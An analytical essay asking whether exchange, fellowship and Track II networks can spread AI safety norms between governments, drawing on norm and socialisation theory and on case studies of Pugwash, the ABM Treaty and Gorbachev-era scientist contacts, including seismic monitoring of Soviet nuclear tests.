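# Can Exchange and Fellowship Networks Spread AI Safety Norms Between Governments?

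## What are exchange and fellowship networks, and what counts as spreading a norm?

Exchange and fellowship networks bring scientists, officials and policy experts from different countries together for study, work or talks, and keep them in touch afterwards. Governments, universities and private foundations have run them on a large scale since the 1950s. Some of the best known dealt with nuclear weapons, such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. Besides building goodwill, funders usually hoped that participants would take home ideas about how a government should handle a dangerous technology, and act on those ideas once they had some influence.

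People who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence now fund fellowships, hold unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, and build ties between the government institutes that test AI models. Whether any of this works depends on each programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done if the programme had never run. Nobody can observe that difference directly, and looking for it requires being clear about what these programmes are and what it would mean for one of them to have spread a norm.

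### The main forms

A study exchange sends people abroad to learn and then brings them home. The Fulbright Program, which the United States Congress created in 1946, pays for students and scholars to travel both to and from the United States. A fellowship is a funded post of fixed length inside an institution, usually with a cohort of fellows and an alumni network. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices, typically for a year. In a secondment, one organisation lends a member of staff to another. The European Commission takes in civil servants from national ministries, which keep paying their salaries. Summer schools are shorter and aimed at younger people. The International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, which Italian physicists founded in 1966, gathers students and early-career researchers to hear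 specialists on arms control.

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks on policy between people who do not formally represent their governments, but they can be closely tied to official talks. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003) describes one example, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which began in 1993 with 13 national committees. It worked alongside the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments of the region discuss security officially. When a topic was too controversial for the forum, governments could move it to the council and continue discussing it there. A proposal that might have failed because of who made it could also be reintroduced without its author's name. Many of the council's participants were officials who also attended the forum's meetings. Chinese officials said openly that the council's unofficial character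 was a fiction, but their government went along with it. Diplomats often call such mixed talks Track 1.5.

These forms involve a trade-off between participants' exposure to new ideas and their power to act on them. A student who spends a year abroad has plenty of time to absorb them but may be decades away from making government decisions. A deputy minister at a dialogue has influence now but perhaps only three days to hear an argument.

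### Expert networks and the leaders who consult them

A network has its best chance of moving policy when its members agree on what the problem is and what to do about it. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. The standard definition is that of Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject. An epistemic community, for Haas, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members share four things:

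- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which measures would help;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound;
- a common policy project, which they pursue because they think people will be better off for it.

Each element excludes a group that looks similar. Economists share a body of knowledge but no single goal, so Haas counts them as a profession, though a narrower school such as the Keynesians could qualify as an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a goal but need not share beliefs about cause and effect. Haas sets a demanding standard for members of an epistemic community, expecting them to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs.

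AI safety researchers may not meet the definition. Many of them share values and a policy aim, but they agree much less about how an AI catastrophe would come about, or about how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in use. These disagreements may matter less than they seem to. The Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control were influential even though, as Emanuel Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation*, they were divided into several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

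Haas argues that ministers listen to such people because of uncertainty. A government facing a problem like the loss of the ozone layer cannot work out its own interests, let alone a policy, until someone explains how causes lead to effects. Leaders do not always notice that they lack this understanding, and often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock disrupts their habits. After a shock, leaders also can no longer tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in power. If the experts then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

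Haas also considers a more cynical reading. Some contributors to the same journal issue drew on organisation theory and expected leaders to defer to credible technical advice, while others drew on political science and expected leaders to take only advice that served their existing goals. A government may consult experts to justify a policy it has already chosen, or to have someone to blame if the policy fails. Haas adds that experts consulted for such reasons sometimes carry policy further than leaders intended, but he also reports that research on scientists in American policymaking found their influence slight and passing at best. An adviser's presence is therefore weak evidence that the advice mattered, and no evidence that it was right. By Haas's own account these communities supply consensus, which can be mistaken, so a well-run network could spread a bad idea as efficiently as a good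 one.

### Knowing, believing and acting

Suppose an official from a technology ministry spends six months at a foreign institute that tests AI models. If she learns how testers check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, she has gained awareness. If she also comes to believe that no company should release a powerful model without that check, she has adopted a norm. If her ministry then requires the check, policy has changed. A programme can succeed completely at raising awareness without changing norms or policy, but the three are easy to confuse, especially for someone who has to report results to a funder.

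Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness". People disapprove when someone breaks a norm, and when someone keeps it they either approve or, if they take the norm for granted, don't react. Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people who feel bound by one tend to justify their actions, and those justifications leave a record. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea but felt compelled to explain why, as it would not have done without an emerging norm against them.

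In the land mine case, a norm existed but policy stayed the same, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring the two separately. Policy can also change without a norm. A ministry might require safety tests to keep foreign competitors out of its market or to match a trading partner's rules, even though no one there believes the tests are a duty.

Three AI safety norms will serve as examples. The first is that developers should test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, for dangerous capabilities before release. Sixteen companies pledged something close to this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second is that developers should report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires this of the makers of the most capable models. The third is that humans should keep control of AI systems, with the ability to oversee,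 correct and stop them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a narrow version of this in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

All three are broader than support for a particular measure. An official can believe firmly in testing before release and still oppose a testing bill because its deadlines are unworkable. They are also more than facts. Someone can know that a model can deceive its testers without holding a view about what its developer should do next.

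A norm can also count as having spread without everyone accepting it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat norms as matters of degree, stronger in some places than in others, and they describe how people in a domestic minority use an international norm to strengthen their position. A returning fellow could do this by citing foreign practice in an argument she was already making before she left. The programme would then have given her new support for her argument without changing her mind, which might still be worth something.

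### Three routes of socialisation

Socialisation is the process by which people or states take on the norms of a group. In *Social States*, a book about China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, Johnston distinguishes three ways this happens: persuasion, social influence and mimicking.

Persuasion changes what a person thinks is true or right. A persuaded official has heard the case and now finds the new course reasonable, without having been paid or threatened. Social influence leaves the official's opinion unchanged. He goes along because a group whose esteem he values will think better of him if he does, or worse of him if he refuses. Johnston complained in 2003 that other scholars lumped these two together as normative "pressure", although one works on beliefs and the other on the wish for status. Mimicking requires less than either. A newcomer who does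 not yet know how to behave copies what others are doing, as a safe first move.

The difference shows when incentives change. A persuaded official still has her original reason to follow the norm. Someone who copies for safety can stop once he knows the setting well enough to find something that suits him better, and someone who complies for status has no reason to continue if the audience leaves or his government stops caring what the audience thinks.

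In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006) described experiments from the 1950s. In one, Black college freshmen listened to a recorded interview about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Depending on the group, the speaker came across as someone with power over rewards, as attractive, as a credible expert, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one that the speaker would see, one that the speaker would not see but with the speaker still on their minds, and one with neither condition. Students who heard the powerful speaker changed their stated opinion only when the speaker would see their answers. The attractive speaker's effect appeared only while the students had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's effect appeared on all three questionnaires. In an earlier experiment,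 Kelman had offered schoolchildren an attractive reward for writing essays in support of a view they did not hold. They conformed more than children he had left freer to choose, but changed their minds less.

Kelman's subjects were students listening to tape recordings, not government officials. His categories also do not match Johnston's exactly, which matters for fellowships. Johnston counts it as persuasion when a listener weighs the evidence, but also when a listener accepts a view because it comes from someone he likes or from a group he belongs to. The second kind looks a lot like the effect of Kelman's attractive speaker. A fellow who adopted her hosts' opinions out of affection may therefore lose them within a year of going home, while one who worked through the argument probably will not. Even then, Kelman allows that competing values can override one that someone has fully absorbed,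 so a belief acquired through persuasion may survive a change of incentives and still not prevail.

Johnston lists the conditions that make persuasion likely. The listener faces something new or threatening and so has a motive to think hard. The persuader is a respected member of a small, close group that the listener belongs to or wants to join. The listener has few settled views that conflict with the message. The listener's superiors leave some room for independent judgement, perhaps because the issue is technical or because they are not paying attention. A small residential fellowship for officials who are new to AI meets these conditions fairly well.

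Persuasion is harder to prove. Johnston asks for evidence that the setting favoured it, that participants' views moved towards the group's after they joined, that their behaviour later changed to match, and that side payments and threats played no part. The last condition is difficult for fellowships to meet, because they come with a stipend, a line on a CV and often a route to the next job. What participants say afterwards is also unreliable evidence. Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, points out that true believers may behave more strategically than anyone else. For example, an official who cares only about safety may tell her minister that testing rules will help exports, because she thinks the minister wants to hear about exports.

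### Four links from a programme to a decision

For a programme to change what a government does through one of its participants, four things have to happen. The participant has to change her mind. She has to reach, or keep, a post that deals with the subject. She needs access to the people deciding at a time when the decision is still open. Finally, her advice has to tip that decision, so that it would have gone differently without her. The chance of the whole is a product:

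P(effect) = P(persuasion) × P(post) × P(access) × P(tipping)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If every one of them were a half, the result would be one in sixteen, and a programme with 48 participants could expect three successes. Those figures are invented, but the multiplication has a practical consequence. A programme that persuades everybody and recruits only people who will never come near a ministry achieves nothing by this path.

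The formula assumes that participants act alone, but they often don't. Haas notes that ties among members of an epistemic community give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and make it harder to recant. Five alumni in one department could well have more than five times the effect of one.

Each link can also seem stronger than it is, for its own reasons. People who apply for a fellowship on AI risk mostly care about AI risk already, so their views at the end are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect. This selection effect also applies to the next link, because good programmes choose ambitious people who would often have risen anyway. Former fellows may then gain access entirely because of a crisis that the programme did nothing to cause. The decision itself may have other causes too. Johnston observes that when a state becomes more cooperative after joining an international institution,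 most scholars of international relations would first look for outside rewards and punishments, or a shift of power among domestic groups. Either could produce a new AI policy in a country with many former fellows.

Officials are easiest to persuade about an issue when their superiors are not paying attention to it, but little is likely to be decided about it soon. When a shock makes the issue urgent, senior politicians take over the decision, bringing their existing commitments and other advisers. An official who changed her mind earlier may then have very little freedom to act on her new view, though she can have a proposal ready.

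Researchers have ways to estimate what would have happened without a network, but none fully separates the network's effect from other influences. Haas's contributors compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. In nuclear arms control, Adler traced the ideas of the American arms controllers to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. But the American government had by then adopted those ideas as its basis for negotiation, so Soviet officials could have learned them from American diplomats as well as from American scientists.

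## Did meetings between scientists change Soviet policy on missile defence?

The 1972 treaty that limited missile defences is probably the best-known success claimed for unofficial diplomacy. In the usual account, American scientists came to believe that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make both superpowers less safe. They convinced Soviet scientists of this at the Pugwash conferences and at smaller meetings that grew out of them. The Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders, who signed the treaty. There is good evidence that the Americans convinced the Soviet scientists, but much weaker evidence that those scientists convinced their leaders, because the Soviet government was secretive.

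### Pugwash and the smaller group that grew from it

A 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists of all political views to meet to discuss the threat from thermonuclear weapons. Organisers struggled to raise money until Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, offered to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia fishing village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists attended in 1957. According to the organisation's own history, republished by the Nobel Prize as *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, seven were American, three Soviet and three Japanese, and the other nine came from seven more countries, including Britain, China and Poland. Participants came as private individuals, which became a Pugwash rule, although the Soviet government chose and monitored its delegates. Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss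 nuclear policy with each other.

Some of the Americans organised a separate Soviet-American Disarmament Study group because a conference with delegates from many countries was a poor place for a long argument between two of them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive, *RG XXI-B*, dates the first efforts to 1961. In 1963 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, became chairman and the Ford Foundation began funding the group. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who also led the Soviet Pugwash delegation, secured his academy's cooperation. The group first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for two weeks of off-the-record talks on topics including missile defence. It met in Moscow the next year, left most of the work to Pugwash for a while, and later resumed its own meetings, which continued until 1975.

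### Why a defence could be dangerous

The American scientists thought that even a missile that can only destroy other missiles could do harm, through its effects on arms races and on crises.

If the United States builds a system that can stop a few hundred warheads, Soviet planners who want to be sure they can still retaliate will add enough warheads and decoys to overwhelm it, which costs less than the defence did. American planners can't tell whether the new warheads are for retaliation or a surprise attack, so they assume the worst and add more of their own. Both countries have then spent heavily and face more warheads than before. At talks in Moscow in December 1967, Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, compared this process to a ratchet, which moves forward but not back. A confidential record of the talks survives, the American Academy of Arts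 and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. George Rathjens, another American at the talks, gave his own country as an example, saying that it was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defences and was perhaps overreacting.

An invented example shows how missile defence can make a crisis more dangerous. Two countries have 1,000 warheads each. A surprise attack by either could destroy 800 of the other's, but the 200 on submarines would survive. The victim would fire those back, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither country dares to strike first. Then one country builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. If its rival attacks first with everything it has, 800 warheads still get through, and the defence hardly matters. But if the country with the defence attacks first, it can stop the whole retaliation. It then has a reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing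 this, has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

The example also shows why a defence matters more as arsenals shrink. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, wanted each side to cut its forces to one or two hundred rockets. He told the Moscow meeting that missile defences would be "extremely unsettling" at that level. They would become reassuring only if both sides gave up all their offensive weapons under inspection, because a defence could then stop the few that somebody had hidden.

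The American argument against missile defence assumed that a government would be willing to leave its people exposed to attack as long as the other side's people were exposed too. In the early 1960s the Soviet military was still planning to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, and Soviet policy treated defending cities as an obvious duty. The argument would have seemed strange in Moscow even to someone who trusted the people making it.

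### How the head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind

Pugwash met in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Ruina had written a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House national security staff. As a courtesy, they showed it to the Soviet delegation first. Gell-Mann described the response in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997. After breakfast, Millionshchikov recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a theory in physics now had to be crazy to be correct, and told the Americans that their paper was "completely crazy". He said people stopped him in Moscow to ask how Soviet science would protect them. The Americans stifled their laughter when he added that a government that refused to protect its people would not get a single vote at the next election.

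That summer Gell-Mann was at a physics conference in Dubna, near Moscow, when Millionshchikov, who had no part in the programme, came through the cafeteria looking for him. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann recalls that Millionshchikov sat down, reminded Gell-Mann of the paper and of what he had said about it, added "it's not so crazy", and left. Gell-Mann thought Millionshchikov had made the trip only to deliver that message. In the months between the two encounters, Millionshchikov had talked informally with other American scientists, and the study group had held its first meeting in Cambridge.

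Gell-Mann was telling an anecdote 33 years after the event, but Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and co-founder of Pugwash, remembered the same change of mind. His account is in the sociologist Metta Spencer's notes of their conversation, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994). Rotblat thought the change took longer, and said that Millionshchikov was still raising objections and asking for more detail at a later meeting in Venice. He concluded that Millionshchikov was presenting the American case to the generals in Moscow and bringing their replies back. If so, Millionshchikov was keeping to the Soviet position in front of foreigners and dissenting from it at home, where dissent could harm him, which suggests that he was not just trying to please his hosts. But Rotblat was guessing at what happened in Moscow, and he got some of his dates wrong.

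These accounts are better evidence of persuasion than most exchange programmes can offer. Millionshchikov started out hostile, so selection can't explain his later view, and he had repeated conversations with people whose technical judgement he respected. He might have changed his mind without those conversations, since the American argument was available in print. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999), the main study of these contacts, found Soviet citizens who turned against missile defence after reading American authors and thinking for themselves. Some of them had no contact with Pugwash, though they seem to have been unusually independent people. In a meeting, a colleague could answer objections and explain why defences were bad for the Soviet Union, whereas American articles explained why they were bad for the United States. The meetings probably brought the argument to senior scientists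 earlier, and to more of them, than reading would have done.

### From the scientists to the leadership

A handful of men around Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, made the decisions that led to the treaty. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in Russian archives and interviewed people on both sides, found that Pugwash scientists had personal or professional ties to them. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet academy, was especially well placed. He argued for a strategy based on deterrence at an important meeting about offensive missiles, and he would have heard about Pugwash from Millionshchikov, his vice-president. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) contrasts the Soviet system with the United States, where scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing. He told Spencer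 that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but that an idea that caught on at the top became policy (Spencer's notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Spencer 1994).

At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a military official from the same delegation argued against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of the political leadership. Soviet delegates did not usually disagree in front of foreigners, so the question was probably still undecided in Moscow.

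In June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that missile defences would feed the arms race. Kosygin rejected the argument. So more than three years after the Udaipur meeting, the scientists had not persuaded the Soviet prime minister, or at least not enough for him to admit it to an American. Yet in October, Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that Millionshchikov had invited a group of Americans to Moscow to discuss the effects of new missiles and defences. Doty added that he had heard Kosygin had approved the idea.

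The record of the talks, held over three days in late December, contains evidence both for and against a change in Soviet thinking. The Soviet side put on the agenda "ways of reducing" ABM systems "and keeping them thin", which would have been hard to imagine at the breakfast in Udaipur. Several more Soviet attendees sat silently in the back row, and some were government officials, so the state heard the discussion directly. But Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer who later joined the Soviet delegation to the official arms talks, rejected a central part of the American theory, that defences had led to multiple warheads. Another participant, Vladimir Khvostov, thought the Americans were the ones who had changed their minds. He was pleased to hear them talk about offence and defence together, which he said they had not done at Udaipur, while Soviet proposals, in his view, had always linked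 the two. Wiesner replied that the Americans had only been starting to think about missile defence in 1964.

Soviet thinking on missile defence had shifted between June and December, but the scientists were not the only possible cause. In September the United States had announced a thin missile defence, aimed mainly at China. Even a Soviet leader who did not care about theories of stability now had a reason to favour limits, because they could stop the Americans from building a better system than his.

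Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, an article by the American physicist Frank von Hippel, credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. Some Soviet testimony also suggests that American physicists had influenced Soviet scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* reports that a group of Soviet scientists wrote to their American counterparts in 1983, recalling that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s. The group was worried about President Reagan's new missile defence programme and wanted to know what the Americans now thought, so they had a reason to be generous about the Americans' earlier influence. Nobody has found much direct evidence of a scientist putting the argument to Brezhnev or Kosygin, but Soviet records of advice on arms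 control are scarce, so this proves little either way. Evangelista himself told Spencer that the archives held less than one might hope.

### What the treaty did

Official talks began in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, together with an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country to defend two places, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. As the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* explains, the treaty prohibited defending the whole national territory. It also banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile base in North Dakota,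 but Congress soon phased it out. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

These terms match the American theory fairly well, because neither side could protect its population and so neither could hope to escape retaliation. The exception is Moscow, where the Soviet government kept a defence system it had already started to build. The Americans at Udaipur had warned against defending big cities, though Gell-Mann considered the defence of a missile base stabilising because it protects the ability to retaliate.

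### Who carried the idea to Moscow?

Adler and Evangelista agree that the idea came from the United States. They disagree about how it reached the Soviet Union, and therefore about how much a private network can do without government support.

In Adler's account, the American experts had to win political support at home before their idea could become the basis of an international agreement. Many had worked on secret government studies in the 1950s, and some changed their minds while doing so. Wiesner, whom *The emergence of cooperation* quotes, was staff director of a 1957 study of American defences whose conclusions convinced him that nobody could really protect the population in a nuclear war. Around 1960 a seminar run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought together Wiesner, Doty, the economist Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Morton Halperin.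 Within a few years Wiesner and Bundy were working in the White House and Halperin in the Pentagon, and Kissinger later ran Nixon's side of the arms talks. The group had rivals, including strategists who thought that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and many senior officers found its theories odd. Adler compares the way ideas compete for political support to the way variants compete in evolution.

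Evangelista puts more weight on contact between scientists. *Unarmed Forces* concludes that foreign activists and scientists were at times crucial in steering Soviet policy towards moderate responses, because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas. He adds that the Soviet government came to justify limits on missile defence with the argument about stability, both in public and in private talks with Americans. Soviet leaders must have learned that argument from someone, and Soviet scientists were promoting it at the time.

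On Adler's account, a network needs a government willing to adopt its ideas and offer them as a deal, so most of the persuading happens at home, while on Evangelista's, scientists can prepare a foreign government for a deal that its diplomats would otherwise refuse. Both could be true of different years. The Americans who went to Moscow in December 1967 were hardly independent of Washington. Officials from the State Department and the arms control agency met them beforehand, and according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost everyone in the scientists' group thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviet government to start official talks. Doty opened the Moscow meeting by telling his hosts that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's.

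### What else could explain the Soviet decision

Soviet leaders could have heard the case against missile defence without scientists. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) cites the recollection of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed to him on 16 January 1964 that both countries give up major ABM systems. The Udaipur meeting took place that same month, so the official channel was at least as early as the unofficial one. The State Department's official history shows that President Johnson pressed Moscow for an agreement on strategic weapons while the Soviet side delayed. American negotiators repeated the arguments once official talks began. The scientists could add trust, because Soviet leaders would naturally suspect an American official who asked them to stop building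 a system in which they had a lead, but would suspect a member of the Soviet academy who said the same thing much less, if at all.

The leaders may also have decided that the technology was useless. Soviet engineers had tried for years to build a working defence, with disappointing results. If every technical adviser was saying by 1970 that no system could stop a serious attack, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty, which let it keep the interceptors around Moscow. Evangelista thinks there was still a good deal of misplaced optimism about missile defence, but the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

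Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted some arms control agreement with the United States, and by then the two countries had roughly equal forces, which made an agreement easier to accept. Evangelista lists that parity among the conditions that favoured cooperation, along with the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. The wish for an agreement doesn't by itself explain why the leaders would give up a weapon they believed in, but combined with doubts about the technology it fully explains the decision, even if nobody in the Politburo had heard of crisis stability.

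The use of the stability argument in Soviet statements does not show which of these explanations is right, because a government that wants a deal has good reason to use the other side's vocabulary. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because people could support it for different purposes, such as disarmament, stability or national advantage, so a signature does not show which purpose a leader had in mind. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), both superpowers used rival versions of the stability argument in the 1980s to promote their own arms control agendas, and the Reagan administration even used it to defend new missiles and a new missile defence programme.

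### How much credit the meetings deserve

This case supports some of the benefits that supporters claim for Track II dialogue much better than others. There is strong evidence that participants changed their minds, but weaker evidence that the meetings caused the change, that the participants then persuaded their government, and that they helped the two countries find terms both could accept. Trust grew between the scientists, but there is little sign that it spread to officials. The meetings did not produce a new idea, since the Americans arrived in Udaipur with the argument already written down. As far as anyone knows, the two governments did not use Pugwash to tell each other about their plans for missile defence.

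Two explanations of the Soviet decision seem about equally likely. Either the leaders had already given up on missile defence and wanted a diplomatic success, in which case the scientists made no difference, or they still had hopes for the technology and needed a reason to abandon it. In the second case, American officials might have supplied that reason on their own. Suppose there was an even chance that the officials would have failed without the scientists' help. The probability that the scientists tipped the decision is then one half times one half, or one in four. The second of these probabilities is little more than a guess, but any reasonable figure puts the chance that the meetings mattered well above zero and well below certainty. That would still be an excellent return for a movement whose American branch took in about $21,000 in 1964, even after adding the Ford Foundation's money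 for the study group.

In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report on 15 years of Pugwash for the leadership of the Soviet academy. He wrote that several of the movement's proposals had later gone to governments and into treaties, and he named six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the partial ban on nuclear tests. Evangelista found the draft in the academy's archive. It is valuable because Millionshchikov was the Soviet scientist who knew the meetings best. However, a review published by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, describes him as seeking to justify continued government support, so the draft deserves about as much weight as any other grant report. Pugwash's own history says only that the meetings helped to lay the groundwork for such treaties.

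Historians and funders keep returning to this case because it seems to have worked, which makes it a poor guide to what an ordinary dialogue achieves. It is more useful for seeing how a dialogue could work at its best, and what it needed here. The Soviet participants had access to the men who decided, met the Americans often enough to argue properly, and promoted a measure that their leaders had other reasons to accept. The scientists did not create those other reasons, and without them the scientists' access might have achieved very little.

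The treaty may also have achieved less than its fame suggests. It was part of the first agreement between the superpowers to limit their strategic weapons, and it made later negotiations easier. But neither country was close to building a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, which the scientists had hoped to prevent.

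## Did foreign contacts shape Soviet arms control under Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until it broke up in December 1991. He halted nuclear tests for more than a year, let Americans visit secret military sites, signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles, and announced a cut of half a million troops without asking for anything in return. Several of his advisers had known Americans for years, through scientific meetings or, in one case, a student exchange. The Soviet economy was failing at the same time, which gave Gorbachev reasons to do much of this even without these contacts, though supporters of such contacts often treat the period as proof that they work.

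### The physicists start talking again

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow this. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who held Millionshchikov's old post as a vice-president of the Soviet academy, formed a committee of Soviet scientists to discuss the plan with Americans. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes how the contacts grew. The committee wrote a letter about missile defence in 1983, and the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had founded, replied that it wanted the treaty strengthened. The two groups then began to visit each other.

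Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, led studies that advised the government not to copy Reagan's system and found that developing ways to defeat it would be much cheaper. Sagdeev and Velikhov had learned from talks with physicists who advised the American government, but they did not depend on those talks. Velikhov had built high-powered lasers himself, and Soviet reviews had already exposed weaknesses in similar proposals.

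Velikhov also had unusually good access to Gorbachev. In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee asked him to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser, so an American needed to convince only Velikhov to get an idea to the Soviet leader.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused.

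In the early 1960s, governments tried to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a treaty that still allowed underground ones, because they could not agree on how to check for hidden tests. Underground explosions shake the ground, but so do earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) reports that it wanted at least eight visits a year, more than Soviet leaders would accept. American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviet Union could muffle a test by a factor of 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern, so that a 10-kiloton explosion might look from a distance like one of about 33 tons. The three physicists call this claim exaggerated, but nobody could dismiss it without a good way to detect weak signals.

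One way to distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake is to record at higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. On 14 September 1979, seismometers in Norway picked up a distant earthquake and, about a minute later, a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan. The earthquake is the obvious event between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Placing instruments close to the test site also helps, but the Americans needed Soviet permission to do that.

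At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov suggested to Frank von Hippel a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, funded by people worried about nuclear war. Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, had been designing clusters of stations around the test sites, and Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that his organisation and the Soviet academy run the stations together. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed the agreement.

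The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They measured the background noise on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the site, and put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from the noise at the surface. They also used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which they needed to know to estimate the size of a nuclear test from its signal. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

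The project directly countered the objection that Soviet secrecy made any ban impossible to check, because Americans were now checking from inside the country. It did not settle how small a hidden test the stations could catch, and American opponents of a ban were still using the cavern argument in the 1990s, as Gronlund (2023) recounts in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

### What the monitoring changed

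The Soviet test moratorium began eleven months before the Americans arrived, so their monitoring cannot have caused it. But allowing the monitoring was itself a change in policy, since Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, and there is a strong case that the scientists helped bring it about. In the 1960s, American officials had argued against missile defence alongside the scientists, but in 1986 the Reagan administration did not want a test ban and was not offering to monitor one. Gorbachev favoured openness and might have shown it some other way, but a private American group gave him a practical way to do so within months.

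The project's next effects were in Washington. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Markey held up the project's first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which passed the measure that summer. Earlier public protest had helped make this possible. About a million people had demonstrated in New York in 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) found that the freeze movement had pushed Reagan into arms talks earlier than he intended.

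The Senate took six more years to agree. President George H. W. Bush signed a law in October 1992 that halted American tests and required negotiations on a full ban, which led to a treaty in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but since 1998 no nuclear-armed state except North Korea has been shown to violate it. The scientists deserve a good deal of credit for the House vote and some for the law. By 1992, though, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and many senators who had thought tests essential in 1986 had less reason to think so.

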